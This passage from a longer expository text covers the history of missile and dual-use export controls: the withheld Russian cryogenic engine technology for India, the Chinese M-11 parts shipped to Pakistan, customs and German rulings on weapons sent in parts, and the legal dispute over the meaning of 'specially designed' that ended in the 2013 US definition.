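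Davis denied that the United States was compensating Russia for the lost revenue. Russia still benefited from the agreement. Koptev told parliament that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million, compared with $350 million from the Indian contract. His figure for the contract is far above Frontline's $128 million, perhaps because he was counting later orders.

On 16 July, according to The Week, the Russian foreign ministry told India's ambassador in Moscow in writing that unforeseen circumstances prevented Glavkosmos from supplying the technology and production equipment. Glavkosmos and ISRO later rewrote the contract.

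| | Contract of January 1991 | Revised terms |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-ready stages | Two | Four |
| Option to buy more | Three | Three, at $3 million each |
| Mock-up stages for ground work | None mentioned | Two |
| Technology to make the stage | Included | Withheld |

India received extra stages instead of the technology. According to Swarajya's *Chandrayaan-3*, U.R. Rao, ISRO's chairman at the time, recalled in a memoir that he had asked for six more engines if he could not have the know-how. India later used the option and received seven stages in all. The government told parliament that the seven cost 4 billion rupees in total (Lok Sabha, *Import of Cryogenic Engines*, 2010).

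Like the regime's guidelines, the agreement was stricter about the means of production than about finished hardware, but it was looser about copying. Under the guidelines, Russia should have obtained India's promise not to copy the stage without consent. India announced in 1994 that it would build an equivalent stage, so either it had made no such promise, Russia had consented, or nobody enforced the promise.

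### What India had already received

The freeze came two and a half years into the contract, and the parties disagreed about how much technology had already reached India. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*, Glavkosmos claimed to have transferred about 80% of it and said the Indians were "ready to produce", but an American diplomatic source replied that they could not complete the engines without the rest. Davis acknowledged only that some information had changed hands early on. Indian scientists said they had drawings of the engine, according to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*.

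Each party had a reason to slant its answer, since Glavkosmos was trying to save its contract and Davis was defending an agreement she had just negotiated. Later events favour the American source's account. India was still far from having a working engine, whatever share of the documents it held.

### Flights on Russian and Indian stages

India's GSLV launcher first flew on 18 April 2001, with a Russian upper stage. Furniss reported in Flight International that the engine stopped 12 seconds early and left the satellite in a lower orbit than planned. The Russian stages were also heavier and less efficient than ISRO had expected. The first satellite weighed only about 1.5 tonnes, although ISRO had designed the rocket to carry 2.5 tonnes.

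ISRO flew six of the seven Russian stages, the last of them in December 2010. Frontline counts only two of those launches as successes. It attributes two of the four failures to the Russian engine or stage and the other two to Indian booster motors. ISRO also counts the 2001 flight as a success.

The project to build an Indian version began in April 1994. Frontline's *Russian route* (2014) describes its progress. The first engine caught fire on the test stand in February 2000, after 13.7 seconds, and was a total loss. An ignition failure cut short the first test of a second engine, which did not pass until February 2002, after a series of nine tests. In November 2007 a complete stage ran on the ground for the full 720 seconds. On the stage's first flight, on 15 April 2010, the liquid hydrogen pump malfunctioned and the rocket failed. The first successful flight, on 5 January 2014, carried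 a 1,980-kilogram satellite.

The GSLV still flies with the Indian stage. In October 2026 it launched a 2,250-kilogram navigation satellite, according to *ISRO Overcomes NVS-02 Setback, Puts NavIC Expansion Back on Track* (Rajasekhar, 2026).

### How much of the delay came from the control

India would have had a home-built stage in early 1997 if ISRO's six-year estimate had been right, but it took 17 years longer. The withheld technology cannot explain all of that delay, because ISRO's forecasts were consistently too optimistic. In July 1993 Rao promised an Indian engine within about four years, while his engineers privately expected to need ten and ended up needing twenty.

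If the six-year plan had also taken twice as long as expected, India would have had its own stage in about 2003, and the loss of the Russian know-how would account for roughly 11 years of the delay. This is a guess based on a single overrun, and there are reasons to think the true figure is lower.

ISRO chose a difficult engine to copy. Before 1991 it had been designing its own, which drove the pumps with a fairly simple arrangement called a gas generator cycle. It dropped that engine after signing the Russian contract. The Russian design used staged combustion, in which the gas that drives the pumps then burns in the main chamber. This is more efficient but harder to build. ISRO copied the design after 1993, expecting to save time and reduce risk. For its next, larger cryogenic engine, it returned to the gas generator cycle, partly to speed up development. Frontline doubts that turning to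 Russia was the best choice.

In the mid-1970s, ISRO had also turned down a French company's offer of cryogenic engine technology for 10 million rupees, a thousandth of the later French price. It did so because it wanted its engineers to concentrate on another engine.

The control delayed India's satellite launches much less than it delayed India's development of its own engine. The government had hoped to fly the GSLV in 1995 or 1996, and the rocket was five years late even with finished Russian stages. The renegotiation and slow deliveries from Glavkosmos caused some of that delay. But from 2001 to 2010 ISRO had Russian stages to fly, and one was still in storage when India's own stage first worked.

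### Drawings, finished engines and the skill to make them

Manufacturing was the slow part. To form the cooling channels in the engine's thrust chamber, Indian firms had to master vacuum brazing, which joins metal parts in an airless furnace. They also had to build a pump that delivers up to 18 kilograms of propellant a second. Gas at more than 500°C drives its turbine, while the pump handles liquids colder than −180°C. A drawing shows the shape of such a pump, but ISRO needed nearly 40 firings of seven engines before it had one that worked in flight.

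India had learned to make an earlier engine by sending about 35 engineers to France, who put in 100 person-years of work on the French original. The settlement with Russia ruled out that much help with production.

India could still get some of what a manufacturer needs from abroad. ISRO bought special materials from Russia, imported brazing equipment and hired a German company to set up a hydrogen plant. Glavkosmos itself helped to build the facility that fills the rocket with propellant. These supplies and facilities did not include the engine's design, but the design would have been of little use without them.

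ISRO also learned from the finished stages. Russia supplied only the propulsion hardware, so Indian engineers had to develop the engine's control electronics, which they tested during firings in Russia. The flights, including the failed ones, gave them data on the loads the stage had to survive. They designed the Indian stage as a direct replacement, with the same connections to the rest of the rocket, and it was lighter than the original.

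A finished stage can also be used for only one launch, so seven stages allowed India at most seven flights, and Russia could have stopped supplying them at any time. Once India could make its own stages, no foreign government could limit how many it flew.

India may soon face a similar choice over a larger Russian engine, the RD-191. The Week's *Russia may possibly fuel ISRO's semi-cryogenic rocket engines* (2026) argues that India should buy the engine now and also make it under licence at home to learn the technology "from the inside". Both countries now belong to the missile regime, but its ban on exporting Category I factories has no exception for members. If Russia follows this rule, selling India the engines will again be easier than selling it the plant to make them.

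## Chinese M-11 missiles for Pakistan: whether crated parts count as a missile

In August 1993, the United States imposed sanctions on China for sending missile parts to Pakistan. Some American intelligence analysts believed that China had sent whole M-11 missiles, packed in crates. The State Department said it could prove only that China had sent parts. The penalty for sending parts was much lighter than the penalty for sending whole missiles.

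The M-11 is a short-range, solid-fuel ballistic missile launched from a truck. China first showed it in 1988. Pakistan ordered missiles, launchers and supporting equipment in a contract that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1996 report that relies heavily on press leaks. Pakistan reportedly paid $83 million in late 1992, when M-11 components arrived, and agreed in August 1994 to pay another $15 million.

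### The sanctions of 1991

In April 1991 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had seen M-11 launch trucks in Pakistan. China may also have delivered dummy missiles for practice. In June the Bush administration sanctioned two Chinese companies, one that launched satellites and one that exported missiles. It stopped licensing exports to China of missile technology, fast computers and satellites for launch on Chinese rockets.

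The administration found that the companies had supplied Category II components. It could have based this finding on the trucks alone, without evidence of a missile, because launch vehicles are in Category II.

The United States waived these sanctions in March 1992, after China promised in writing to follow the missile regime's guidelines. By then the press had already reported that China had sent Pakistan guidance units for the M-11. In December 1992 newspapers reported that intelligence analysts had spotted perhaps two dozen M-11s in Pakistan. Some American officials argued that China might not have broken the guidelines if it had modified the missiles, presumably to keep them below the range and payload limits.

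### Two findings and two penalties

State Department officials could decide how much evidence to demand before concluding what China had sent, but once they reached a conclusion, US law fixed the penalty. The department's spokesman, Michael McCurry, told reporters that officials had no latitude after that point, according to *China, Pakistan Hit by US Sanctions for Missile Deal* (Scherr and Dybvik, 1993).

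For a Category II finding, US officials had to show that foreign organisations had knowingly sent items on the missile regime's list to a country outside the regime, and that the items contributed to a missile above the regime's range and payload threshold. According to the US State Department's *US Imposes Sanctions Against China and Pakistan* (1993), the penalty barred the organisations for two years from new American export licences for listed items and from US government contracts involving those items. McCurry expected this to affect $400 million to $500 million of trade a year, mainly in satellites.

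A Category I finding required a complete missile or complete subsystem, and its penalty would also have restricted Chinese exports to the United States. In the 1996 Washington Post article *Report Cites China-Pakistan Missile Links*, Smith estimated that up to several billion dollars of these exports were at risk.

On 25 August 1993 the department announced the lighter penalty for Pakistan's defence ministry and about ten Chinese organisations. Lynn Davis, who had led the July talks on the Russian engines, found "unambiguous evidence" of a Category II transfer but "ambiguity" about Category I. She told reporters that conclusive evidence of an M-11 in Pakistan would have led to the heavier penalty.

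McCurry's list of Category I items that day included rocket stages, engines and guidance sets, although Davis spoke as if only a whole missile would count. Crates containing all the parts of an M-11 would contain at least one stage, so taking the missile apart did not move the shipment into Category II, as long as the stage was usable in a missile above the threshold. The department's difficulty was showing what the crates contained.

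### Evidence from closed crates

Two months before the sanctions, Down To Earth's *Missile collusion* (1993) reported that US intelligence had proof of a shipment of components that Pakistan could assemble into its own version of the M-11. By July 1995, most of the US intelligence community reportedly believed that more than 30 M-11s were in crates at Sargodha air base, west of Lahore. The Congressional Research Service lists the reported evidence as intercepted messages, informants' accounts and satellite photographs of the crates; there was no photograph of a missile outside its crate.

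A missile on its launch truck is recognisable in a photograph, but a closed crate reveals little more than its size, and could hold a missile, several motor cases or one of the practice dummies. Estimates therefore varied. The Federation of American Scientists page *Hatf-3 / Shaheen-I / M-11* says there may be more than 30 missiles at Sargodha but also mentions reports of as many as 84. It dates the delivery of unassembled missiles to 1993, whereas the Wisconsin Project's *China’s Missile Sales to Islamabad Worry Washington* reports that intelligence officials thought they had probably been there since November 1992.

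In June 1996 Smith described a draft assessment in which all the US intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that Pakistan had complete M-11s. Policymakers had repeatedly said they lacked concrete evidence. The agencies disagreed about whether missiles in crates were "operational". The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency argued that a Pakistani army unit, trained by Chinese experts, could probably deploy them within days. The State Department's intelligence bureau replied that the missiles would not be operational until the unit had taken them out and trained with them. The answer mattered to India, but it did not affect the sanctions, because the law penalised the transfer whether or not Pakistan was ready to fire the missiles.

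The State Department's caution was reasonable in 1993 but harder to defend by 1996, when its own intelligence bureau disputed whether the missiles were ready for use but not that they were in Pakistan. The Clinton administration also had reasons to avoid the heavier penalty, since it wanted better relations with China and the satellite makers Hughes and Martin Marietta had lobbied against even the lighter sanctions. Because the department's public account of the law gave no standard of proof, officials could keep demanding concrete evidence, and Pakistan could withhold it by leaving the crates shut.

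### China's and Pakistan's positions

China and Pakistan denied any transfer of M-11s and told American officials that China had kept its commitment to the guidelines. Washington called that answer unsatisfactory. After the 1993 sanctions, China threatened to end the commitment.

China had not joined the regime, and its embassy in Washington later pointed out that the members had drawn up the rules without it. Chinese officials also questioned why missiles should face stricter rules than combat aircraft. President Jiang Zemin criticised American sales of F-16 fighters to Taiwan when he met Clinton in November 1993. Pakistani leaders said openly that they wanted missiles for their country's security.

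In August 1996 the Washington Post reported that China was supplying blueprints and equipment for a missile plant in Rawalpindi. American agencies disagreed about whether the plant would make major components or whole copies of the M-11. Pakistan's foreign minister denied the report, but said his country reserved the right to develop anything for its defence with its own resources. The Chinese foreign ministry called the report "entirely groundless".

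### The 1994 statement on "inherent capability"

On 4 October 1994 the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, and the Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, signed a joint statement on missiles. The United States would lift the 1993 sanctions, and China would then stop exporting ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Both men presented this as the end of a long disagreement (Christopher and Qian, *The US and China*, 1994).

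The wording mattered because press reports gave the M-11 a range of about 290 kilometres. The US State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) explains that the ban covered any missile with enough energy to reach the threshold, whatever range and payload its maker had advertised or demonstrated. China had now accepted the regime's rule that range can be traded against payload, and therefore the American view that the M-11 exceeded the threshold.

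A rough calculation shows how little an advertised range of 290 kilometres proves. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile's greatest range depends on its speed when the motor burns out:

*R = v² / g*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. A range of 290 kilometres needs a speed of about 1,686 metres per second, and 300 kilometres needs about 1,715, only 1.7% more. If the missile reaches 290 kilometres with a warhead heavier than 500 kilograms, it could easily gain the extra speed by carrying a lighter one.

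China promised a flat ban, which was stricter than the regime's own presumption of denial. But the signed text covered only missiles, while the sanctions of 1991 and 1993 were both about parts. Scherr (1994), in *U.S., China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports*, reported that the ban applied to missiles "and their components", but those words do not appear in the statement. China did reaffirm its general commitment to the guidelines, which cover parts, but the State Department said it still had to work toward a Chinese commitment to control exports under the current version.

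The statement also left open whether a disassembled missile counted as a missile, which China had promised never to export, or only as a set of parts, which fell under the looser general commitment.

### The outcome in 2000

The United States lifted the sanctions on China in November 1994 but kept those on Pakistan. In June 1995 newspapers reported a CIA finding that China had delivered more parts usable in M-11s within the previous three months.

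On 21 November 2000, China made a broader promise not to help any country develop ballistic missiles above the same threshold, and to publish a list of parts and dual-use items that needed an export licence. In return, the United States waived sanctions on Chinese organisations for their past help to Pakistan and Iran. Scoblic (2000), in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*, reports that the United States did impose sanctions on Pakistan's defence ministry and its Upper Atmosphere Research Commission for their part in transfers of complete missile systems.

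The United States thus made a Category I finding seven years after Davis said the evidence was ambiguous. The State Department did not specify what China had supplied, so the finding may not have concerned the crates at Sargodha. The finding also had little effect on the parties, because the Chinese suppliers escaped the penalty and Pakistan was already under other American sanctions.

Chinese supplies to Pakistan's missile programme appear to have continued. The State Department imposed sanctions on several more Chinese suppliers in April and September 2024, according to a 2025 briefing by the Congressional Research Service.

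### Unassembled goods in customs law

Customs officers often have to decide whether a set of parts counts as the finished article, because the two can carry different import duties. Most countries classify goods under the World Customs Organization's Harmonized System. Under its general rule 2(a), officers classify an incomplete article as the finished one if it already has the finished article's "essential character", and they classify an article in pieces as if it were assembled.

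The World Customs Organization's *General rules for the interpretation of the harmonized system* gives the example of a bicycle without its saddle and tyres. There is no fixed list of what gives an article its essential character, but for goods made of several components, the notes to another rule suggest looking at each component's bulk, weight, value or role in the product's use.

The difficulty of assembly is irrelevant under Rule 2(a). The importer may have to bolt, rivet or weld the parts together, but the parts must need no further work. Customs officers classify any surplus parts separately. A shipment containing every finished part of an M-11 would therefore count as a missile, even if only Chinese technicians could assemble it. But the rule is for customs classification and had no role in the American sanctions decision.

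Rule 2(a) applies to goods "as presented", which caused a dispute over car parts that arrived in separate shipments. This time China wanted the parts to count as the whole. It charged a 25% duty on parts with the essential character of a vehicle and 10% on ordinary parts, according to *China* (Cho, 2008), a brief to the World Trade Organization's appeal judges. From 2005 it also charged the higher rate on parts from several shipments if a factory in China later built them into a car and they met certain criteria.

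China argued that importers could otherwise avoid the duty on cars by splitting a kit between shipments. The United States replied, in USTR's *Rebuttal Submission of the United States* (2007), that China had produced no evidence of any importer doing so.

The World Trade Organization's panel sided with the United States, the European Communities and Canada, which had brought the case. USTR's *U.S. Appellee Submission* (2008) recounts that the panel read "as presented" to mean the moment when goods reach customs. Parts that arrived at different times therefore did not count as a car. China cited a 1995 decision by the Harmonized System's committee, which left "split consignments" to each country's rules. The panel took that phrase to mean a single consignment that a carrier had divided for transport.

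The panel's reading of Rule 2(a) was a fallback and did not decide the case. China lost its appeal on the charge in December 2008 because the appeal judges held that it was not an ordinary customs duty, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The AB Report on China-Auto Parts* (2008).

Countries can still treat several shipments as one article. Law Insider's *Unassembled or Disassembled Goods* reproduces an example from a trade agreement, in which a Japanese company sends a very large gas turbine to Malaysia in several shipments. Malaysian customs classifies them together as an assembled turbine. But buyers cannot turn separate goods into a single article by combining them after they arrive. In *Abb Inc v. United States*, an American appeals court held that three electric cables were separate articles, even though workers bundled them after importation.

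### Weapons in parts under German law

German courts have dealt with weapons in pieces under criminal law. Germany's War Weapons Control Act requires a permit to transport or export anything on its list of war weapons. BGH (1995), a judgment of the Federal Court of Justice, concerns how to classify objects split into parts or kits. The principle is "leichte Herrichtbarkeit", roughly, being easy to make ready for use.

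BGH (2019) applies a similar test to altered rifles. In 2005 a German dealer ordered 400 rifles from an Iranian manufacturer, which built them from modified AK-47 parts so that they could not fire automatically. The parts needed to restore automatic fire cost about €152 to €165 online, and a reasonably handy person could fit them with ordinary tools in under an hour. Half of the rifles had a further modification that added about 15 minutes to the work.

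The court held that the rifles were still war weapons, because anyone who looked up the method could restore them with little effort and fairly simple means. It did not matter whether restoring them meant removing an obstruction, adding a missing part or both. The court upheld the dealer's convictions for transporting two of the rifles and exporting 329 others to Switzerland without the required permits. The Federal Criminal Police Office had concluded that the rifles were not war weapons, but it had wrongly assumed that restoring them required drilling into the housing.

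The judgment also cites German finance ministry guidance that a weapon stays on the list until repair is impossible or would cost far more than a working weapon justifies, and that any doubt leaves it on the list. In the M-11 case, doubt led to the lighter finding. The cases differ, though, because the German court knew exactly what the dealer had exported.

Under German law, whether a part on its own counts as a war weapon depends on how the war weapons list is worded. In BGH (2000), a dealer had brought 24 sets of submachine-gun parts from Switzerland, including working grips. The list named submachine guns, their barrels and their bolts, but not their grips. The court therefore held that the grips were not war weapons, although it upheld his conviction under ordinary weapons law. The list covers missile parts more broadly. Messe Berlin's extract from it, *Auszug aus der Kriegswaffenliste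 (KWKG)*, has separate entries for missile engines and launchers.

### Comparing the tests

| Question | Missile regime and US sanctions | Customs Rule 2(a) | German war weapons law |
|---|---|---|---|
| How complete must the set be? | One complete subsystem is enough for Category I | It must have the essential character of the finished article | Parts may be missing if they are cheap and easy to get |
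| Does difficult assembly matter? | There is no such test | No, if the parts need no further work | Yes, under the test for altered rifles |
| Do separate deliveries count together? | The list has no rule for adding them up | No, on the WTO panel's reading, but countries set rules for split consignments | The rifle judgment did not address this, but it counted parts available elsewhere |

The German test of easy assembly works better for rifles than for missiles. Chinese experts reportedly planned to visit Pakistan in 1994 to unpack and assemble M-11s and train soldiers to use them. A court that required assembly to be possible for anyone with simple tools might decide that the crates did not contain a missile. But the buyer was an army, so the relevant test was how quickly that army could assemble the missiles with the help available. The CIA's estimate of a few days came closer to measuring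 this.

Staged deliveries are a problem under all three sets of rules. According to the press reports, launch trucks were in Pakistan by April 1991, guidance units arrived by January 1992 and more components followed in late 1992. The trucks were in Category II, and a government might also have put the guidance units there, under the exception for shorter-range missiles. The guidelines contain no formula for deciding when separate deliveries amount to a missile.

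The reasoning in the German rifle case comes closest to providing one, because the court counted parts that the dealer had never sold. By the same logic, a missile supplier could not avoid export controls by leaving out one component that the buyer could easily get elsewhere. The reasoning would not cover a shipment that lacked a guidance set or a rocket motor, because few other suppliers could provide those.

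## The press control panel sold to India: what "specially designed" means

A US case that began in 1993 was about whether a single part belonged to a controlled machine or an uncontrolled one, whereas the M-11 dispute was about how many parts make a missile. Fiber Materials, an American company, had shipped an industrial press and its control panel to India in April 1988 without an export licence. The press was slightly too small to need a licence, but the panel could also run larger presses that did. The case lasted until 2008, largely because officials, lawyers and judges could not agree on what "specially designed" had meant in 1988. The United States did not adopt a general definition until 2013.

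### A press just under the limit

A hot isostatic press heats material in a closed chamber and squeezes it equally from all sides, which makes it denser and stronger. Carbon composites treated this way are suitable for rocket parts, including parts of missiles that can carry nuclear weapons. In 1988 the US control list covered presses with a chamber at least 5 inches (127 millimetres) across, as well as "specially designed" components, accessories and controls for those presses.

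In 1985 Fiber Materials agreed, through its British subsidiary, to supply an Indian defence laboratory with a control panel and a press with an 18-inch chamber. Britain had the same 5-inch limit, and the company could not get a licence there. In January 1987 the two sides changed the order to a 4.9-inch press, which the company would ship from the United States. On the same day the company's president, Maurice Subilia, said in a signed letter that the equipment supplied with the press would have "added capacity" for a larger one later. The last appeal judgment in *United States v. Lachman*, by Boudin (2008), gives the clearest account of these dealings.

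In March 1988 the company also agreed to provide a larger press. It arranged for Swiss and English firms to make the components and ship them directly to India, so the larger press needed no American licence. The small press and the panel left the United States the next month. In April 1991 the company's engineers assembled the larger press in India and connected the American panel to it. They warned the laboratory that running both presses from one panel was impractical, and the company then contracted to supply a simpler panel for the small press.

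The small press had two heating zones, but the panel had controllers for five, with a switch that turned three of them off. Prosecutors also presented evidence that Subilia had told his engineers to copy the design of a panel for 20-inch presses, according to the appeal judgment in *United States v. Lachman* (Dyk, 2004).

In March 1995 a jury convicted Fiber Materials and one of its subsidiaries, along with Subilia and Walter Lachman, the company's chairman and main owner. The defendants had argued that the panel's designers meant it only for the small press, but that was hard to believe because five heating zones would have ruined that press's structure.

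### Four meanings of one phrase

The 1988 control list used "specially designed" more than 100 times without defining it, so the trial judge, Douglas Woodlock, had to give the jury his own definition. He told the jurors that the panel was specially designed for a large press if its makers had intended it to control one and it could do so effectively when shipped. The panel could meet this definition even if it could also run a small press.

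After the verdict, defence lawyers gathered documents and sworn statements that supported other definitions of "specially designed". Woodlock (2003) reviewed this evidence at length in *United States v. Lachman*. The definitions fall into four groups, and the choice among them could decide the case.

| Meaning | Who used it | Did the panel need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use: the part works only with the controlled item | American delegates at a CoCom meeting in 1975, and several former Commerce Department officials | No, in Woodlock's view |
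| Special feature: the part has a feature responsible for the controlled performance | An industry group, in a proposal of 1985 | Probably, because of the three extra heating controllers |
| Intended use: the maker meant the part for the controlled item, and it works with it | Woodlock, in his instructions to the jury | Yes |
| Capability: the part can work with the controlled item | A Commerce Department official, in some of his testimony | Yes |

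The best evidence that "specially designed" meant exclusive use was the official record, dated 9 April 1975, of a CoCom meeting on machines for making jet engines and turbine blades. The American delegates said that the phrase meant "an equipment used solely for a particular purpose". They added that CoCom had used the phrase where it was difficult to define exactly what it wanted to embargo. The defence obtained the document from a trial in Darmstadt, Germany.

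Other CoCom records were less helpful to the defendants. In 1978 American delegates said that a metal-forming press could count as "specially designed" for the aircraft industry if it had capabilities that other presses lacked, even if another industry could use it too.

Commerce Department officials disagreed among themselves. Richard Sheil, a senior licensing officer, said he had taught the exclusive-use definition at public seminars for exporters. Two people remembered hearing it from him in San Diego in March 1988, a month before the panel left for India. Surendra Dhir, who ran the department's technical office for industrial machinery, said that a panel able to run a large press needed a licence unless the exporter permanently disabled the extra capacity. Fiber Materials had fitted only a switch, which did not disable that capacity permanently.

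The government also changed its position. Before the trial, its witnesses said that "specially designed" had a single meaning across the control list. Afterwards, the government argued that officials had used a narrow meaning for electronics and a broader one for industrial machinery. The 1975 record undermined that argument, because the American delegates had given their narrow definition while discussing industrial machinery.

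### The acquittal of 2003

Woodlock concluded that his instruction to the jury had been "fundamentally wrong". Several of the meanings would have been reasonable, but the Commerce Department had never adopted any of them for presses. Under the US Constitution, a criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids and limit officials' discretion in enforcing it. Woodlock held that the entry for presses failed both requirements, and in July 2003 he acquitted the defendants.

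He did so reluctantly. He called their conduct "reprehensible" and had no doubt that they had tried to profit from imprecise rules without regard for national security.

The government pointed out that exporters could ask the department whether they needed a licence. Dhir had testified that the phrase "specially designed" "was always something that was not clear" and that exporters should therefore seek guidance. Woodlock thought this made matters worse, since it let officials decide what a criminal law meant one case at a time, in confidential replies.

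### The reversal of 2004

In October 2004 a federal appeals court reinstated the convictions. Judge Dyk, who wrote the opinion, found that dictionaries supported reading "specially designed" to mean either exclusive use or intended use. He chose between the two readings based on Congress's aims for the export law, which were to protect national security without unduly restricting trade.

If the rule covered only parts used exclusively with controlled items, an exporter could evade it by giving any part a second, permitted use. The court therefore held that a part is specially designed for a controlled item if its maker intended it to work with that item and it actually can. A part that could work with the item only in theory is not covered.

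Dyk gave no weight to the officials' statements or the CoCom records. He wrote that an agency's interpretation could count only if it was formal and public. The government had kept the 1975 record classified even during the case, and Sheil's seminars were public but informal. If remarks at seminars could serve as a defence, people planning to break the law could attend and plant useful questions.

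The court held that a law is not void for vagueness just because it needs interpretation. Exporters are businesses that can consult lawyers, and Fiber Materials could have asked the department for a written opinion.

Woodlock had the better argument for an honest exporter, who could have heard Sheil speak in San Diego and reasonably concluded that a panel for both sizes of press needed no licence. But nothing suggests that the defendants thought so at the time. Boudin noted in 2008 that neither Subilia nor Lachman claimed at the trial to have believed in the exclusive-use reading. Before the trial they had a sworn statement from a former official who supported that reading, but they chose not to call him. Some of the defence's later witnesses also told the government that the panel would have needed a licence even under the defence's definition. Boudin thought that the officials who spoke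 of exclusive use had mainly wanted to exclude general-purpose goods, not parts built for a controlled machine.

Clif Burns criticized the court's test in *"Specially Designed" May Not Mean What You Think It Means* (Export Law Blog, 2007). He worried that sellers of an uncontrolled product would have to check whether each component, such as the power supply, could also serve a controlled version. The intent requirement was meant to prevent this. Burns accepted that it might work for the Indian panel, which had more capacity than the small press needed, but he asked how anyone could tell in other cases whether a part was meant for a controlled item or just happened to fit it.

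### Sentences and the final appeal

The defendants received light sentences in November 2005. Woodlock had calculated that the federal guidelines recommended 41 to 51 months in prison for each man, but he put both on probation for three years. Lachman had to spend the first year confined to his home. Subilia had to spend six months in a supervised residence, then a year confined to his home. The two men and the company each had to pay a $250,000 fine.

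The government appealed the sentences as too lenient but later withdrew its appeal. Lachman and the two companies appealed their convictions, and in March 2008 the appeals court rejected their arguments. It held that the jury could infer that Lachman knew what the panel was for. He had spoken with Subilia about the project every day, and he later boasted that he would get around the Commerce Department by having parts made elsewhere and putting them together in India.

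The loss of export rights may have hurt the company more. In March 2007 the Commerce Department barred Lachman, Subilia and Fiber Materials from exporting until November 2015, according to Export Law Blog.

### The missile regime's definition and Wassenaar's silence

The defendants had also relied on the missile regime's definition, which requires exclusive use. The regime added this definition to its annex in 1991, and the Commerce Department copied it into American regulations with the label "MTCR context". Dyk held that the label limited the definition to goods controlled for missile reasons, which did not include the presses in this entry. He thought the label was, if anything, evidence that the department normally gave "specially designed" a wider meaning.

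The panel could run an uncontrolled press, so it would not have been specially designed under the missile regime's definition. But the regime's list might still have covered it under an entry for equipment and process controls used to increase the density of composite rocket nozzles and nose tips. In 1991 the members changed that entry's wording from "specially designed" to "designed or modified", which also covers items that have other uses.

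Witnesses in the Lachman case disagreed about the reason for this change. Bruce Webb, a Commerce Department engineer who had taken part in the negotiations, said the new wording kept the entry's scope the same after the members had narrowed the definition of "specially designed". William Root, a former State Department official who had negotiated at CoCom, said the members wanted to cover more goods. On either account, the missile regime could define the term narrowly because it also had broader phrases, including "usable in". The entry for presses had only one phrase for the American court to apply, and that phrase had to cover every part that mattered.

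CoCom's list never defined "specially designed", and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had not done so by 2012. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012), a proposal from the Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, stated that of the four export control regimes, only the missile regime had defined it. Two Wassenaar members can therefore copy the same entry into their laws and require licences for different parts. In 1986, German delegates had told CoCom that varying the meaning from item to item would have "a disastrous effect on the administration of the controls".

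### Why the United States rewrote its rules for parts

The Commerce Department asked the public in 1997 for help defining "specially designed". In 2001 it still had no definition, and an official told an advisory committee that "the more we discuss it, the less likely we are" to finish that year. The department acted because of a larger reform that President Obama started in August 2009.

The United States has two main control lists. The State Department's Munitions List covers weapons and other military goods, and the Commerce Control List covers dual-use items and, since the reform, many less sensitive military goods. Before the reform, the Munitions List relied on blanket entries for parts, which American regulations call "catch-all" paragraphs. One entry covered every part "specifically designed or modified" for military aircraft, with exceptions for tyres, some propellers and certain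 standard civil equipment. These paragraphs depend on what a part is for, unlike the catch-all controls on unlisted goods, which depend on who is buying.

The blanket entries put minor parts under the same strict rules as important ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013), which began the reform, gave three reasons for it: American forces could work more easily with allies who used compatible equipment, foreign manufacturers would have less reason to avoid American parts, and officials could spend more time on the exports that worried them most.

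The plan was to name the most sensitive parts on the Munitions List and move the rest to the Commerce list. Ideally the Commerce list would have named its parts too, but the Commerce Department had no such lists ready. Writing them would have taken many years and required the agreement of the international regimes, whose own lists use "specially designed" throughout. So the department created new blanket entries for the parts it was taking over, and tried to define "specially designed" more clearly. It admitted that the old problems "would largely be transferred from one set of regulations to another".

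The department wanted a definition that exporters, prosecutors and juries could all apply. It wanted to exclude simple parts such as springs and bolts, and it didn't want anyone to have to "divine the intentions of the original designer". Leaving out the designer's intention would have been a clear break with the Lachman judgment, which made it part of the test.

The first draft of the definition came out in July 2011. Most people who commented on it had concerns, and many found its exceptions hard to understand. The draft would have controlled some parts designed for both military and civil products, or for no particular product. The status of some parts would have been unknown until somebody first used them. The department published a second draft in June 2012 and the final rule in April 2013. The rule took effect on 15 October 2013.

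### Catch and release

The definition first uses a broad test to "catch" items that may be specially designed, then "releases" some of the parts through a list of exceptions. An exporter needs the definition only where an entry on the control list uses the phrase "specially designed". The current text is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*.

An item can be caught in two ways. The first applies if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function described in the control list. It is mainly for finished products and materials, which have no further exceptions. Its wording is close to the special-feature test that industry proposed in 1985.

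For example, one entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosives electrically. Somebody could use a garage door opener to trigger a bomb, but the entry does not cover it because it has a short range and simple encoding, and nothing about its design is peculiar to explosives. The entry would cover a transmitter with a longer range and signals specific to blasting caps.

The other way is much broader. It catches parts, components, accessories, attachments and software for use in or with any item described on either control list. The 2012 draft would have caught a component only if the controlled item needed it to function as designed, but the current text has no such limit.

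A part that is caught is still not specially designed if it meets any of the six exceptions below. The State Department's version of the definition, reproduced in eCFR's *Specially designed*, has the same structure but only five exceptions.

| Exception | Commerce Department | State Department |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier ruling | Officials have already placed the part outside the control list, or in an entry that does not use "specially designed" | Officials have ruled that the part falls under the Commerce Department's rules |
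| Common hardware | The part is a fastener, washer, spacer, insulator, grommet, bushing, spring, wire or solder, whatever its shape | The same |
| Equivalent already in use | The part matches one used in a product that has reached production and is unlisted or under anti-terrorism controls only | The part matches one used in a product that has reached production and is not named on the Munitions List |
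| Developed for both | The developer knew that the part would serve controlled products and also products that are unlisted or under anti-terrorism controls only | The developer knew that the part would serve products on the Munitions List and also other products |
| General purpose | The developer had no particular product or type of product in mind | The same |
| Developed for less sensitive products | The developer knew that the part would serve only unlisted products, or a mix of unlisted products and those under anti-terrorism controls only | None |

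Anti-terrorism controls are the lightest on the Commerce list, and the department treats products subject only to these controls much like unlisted ones. An exporter who cannot find a suitable exception can ask for a ruling, but the Commerce, State and Defense departments must all agree to release the part.

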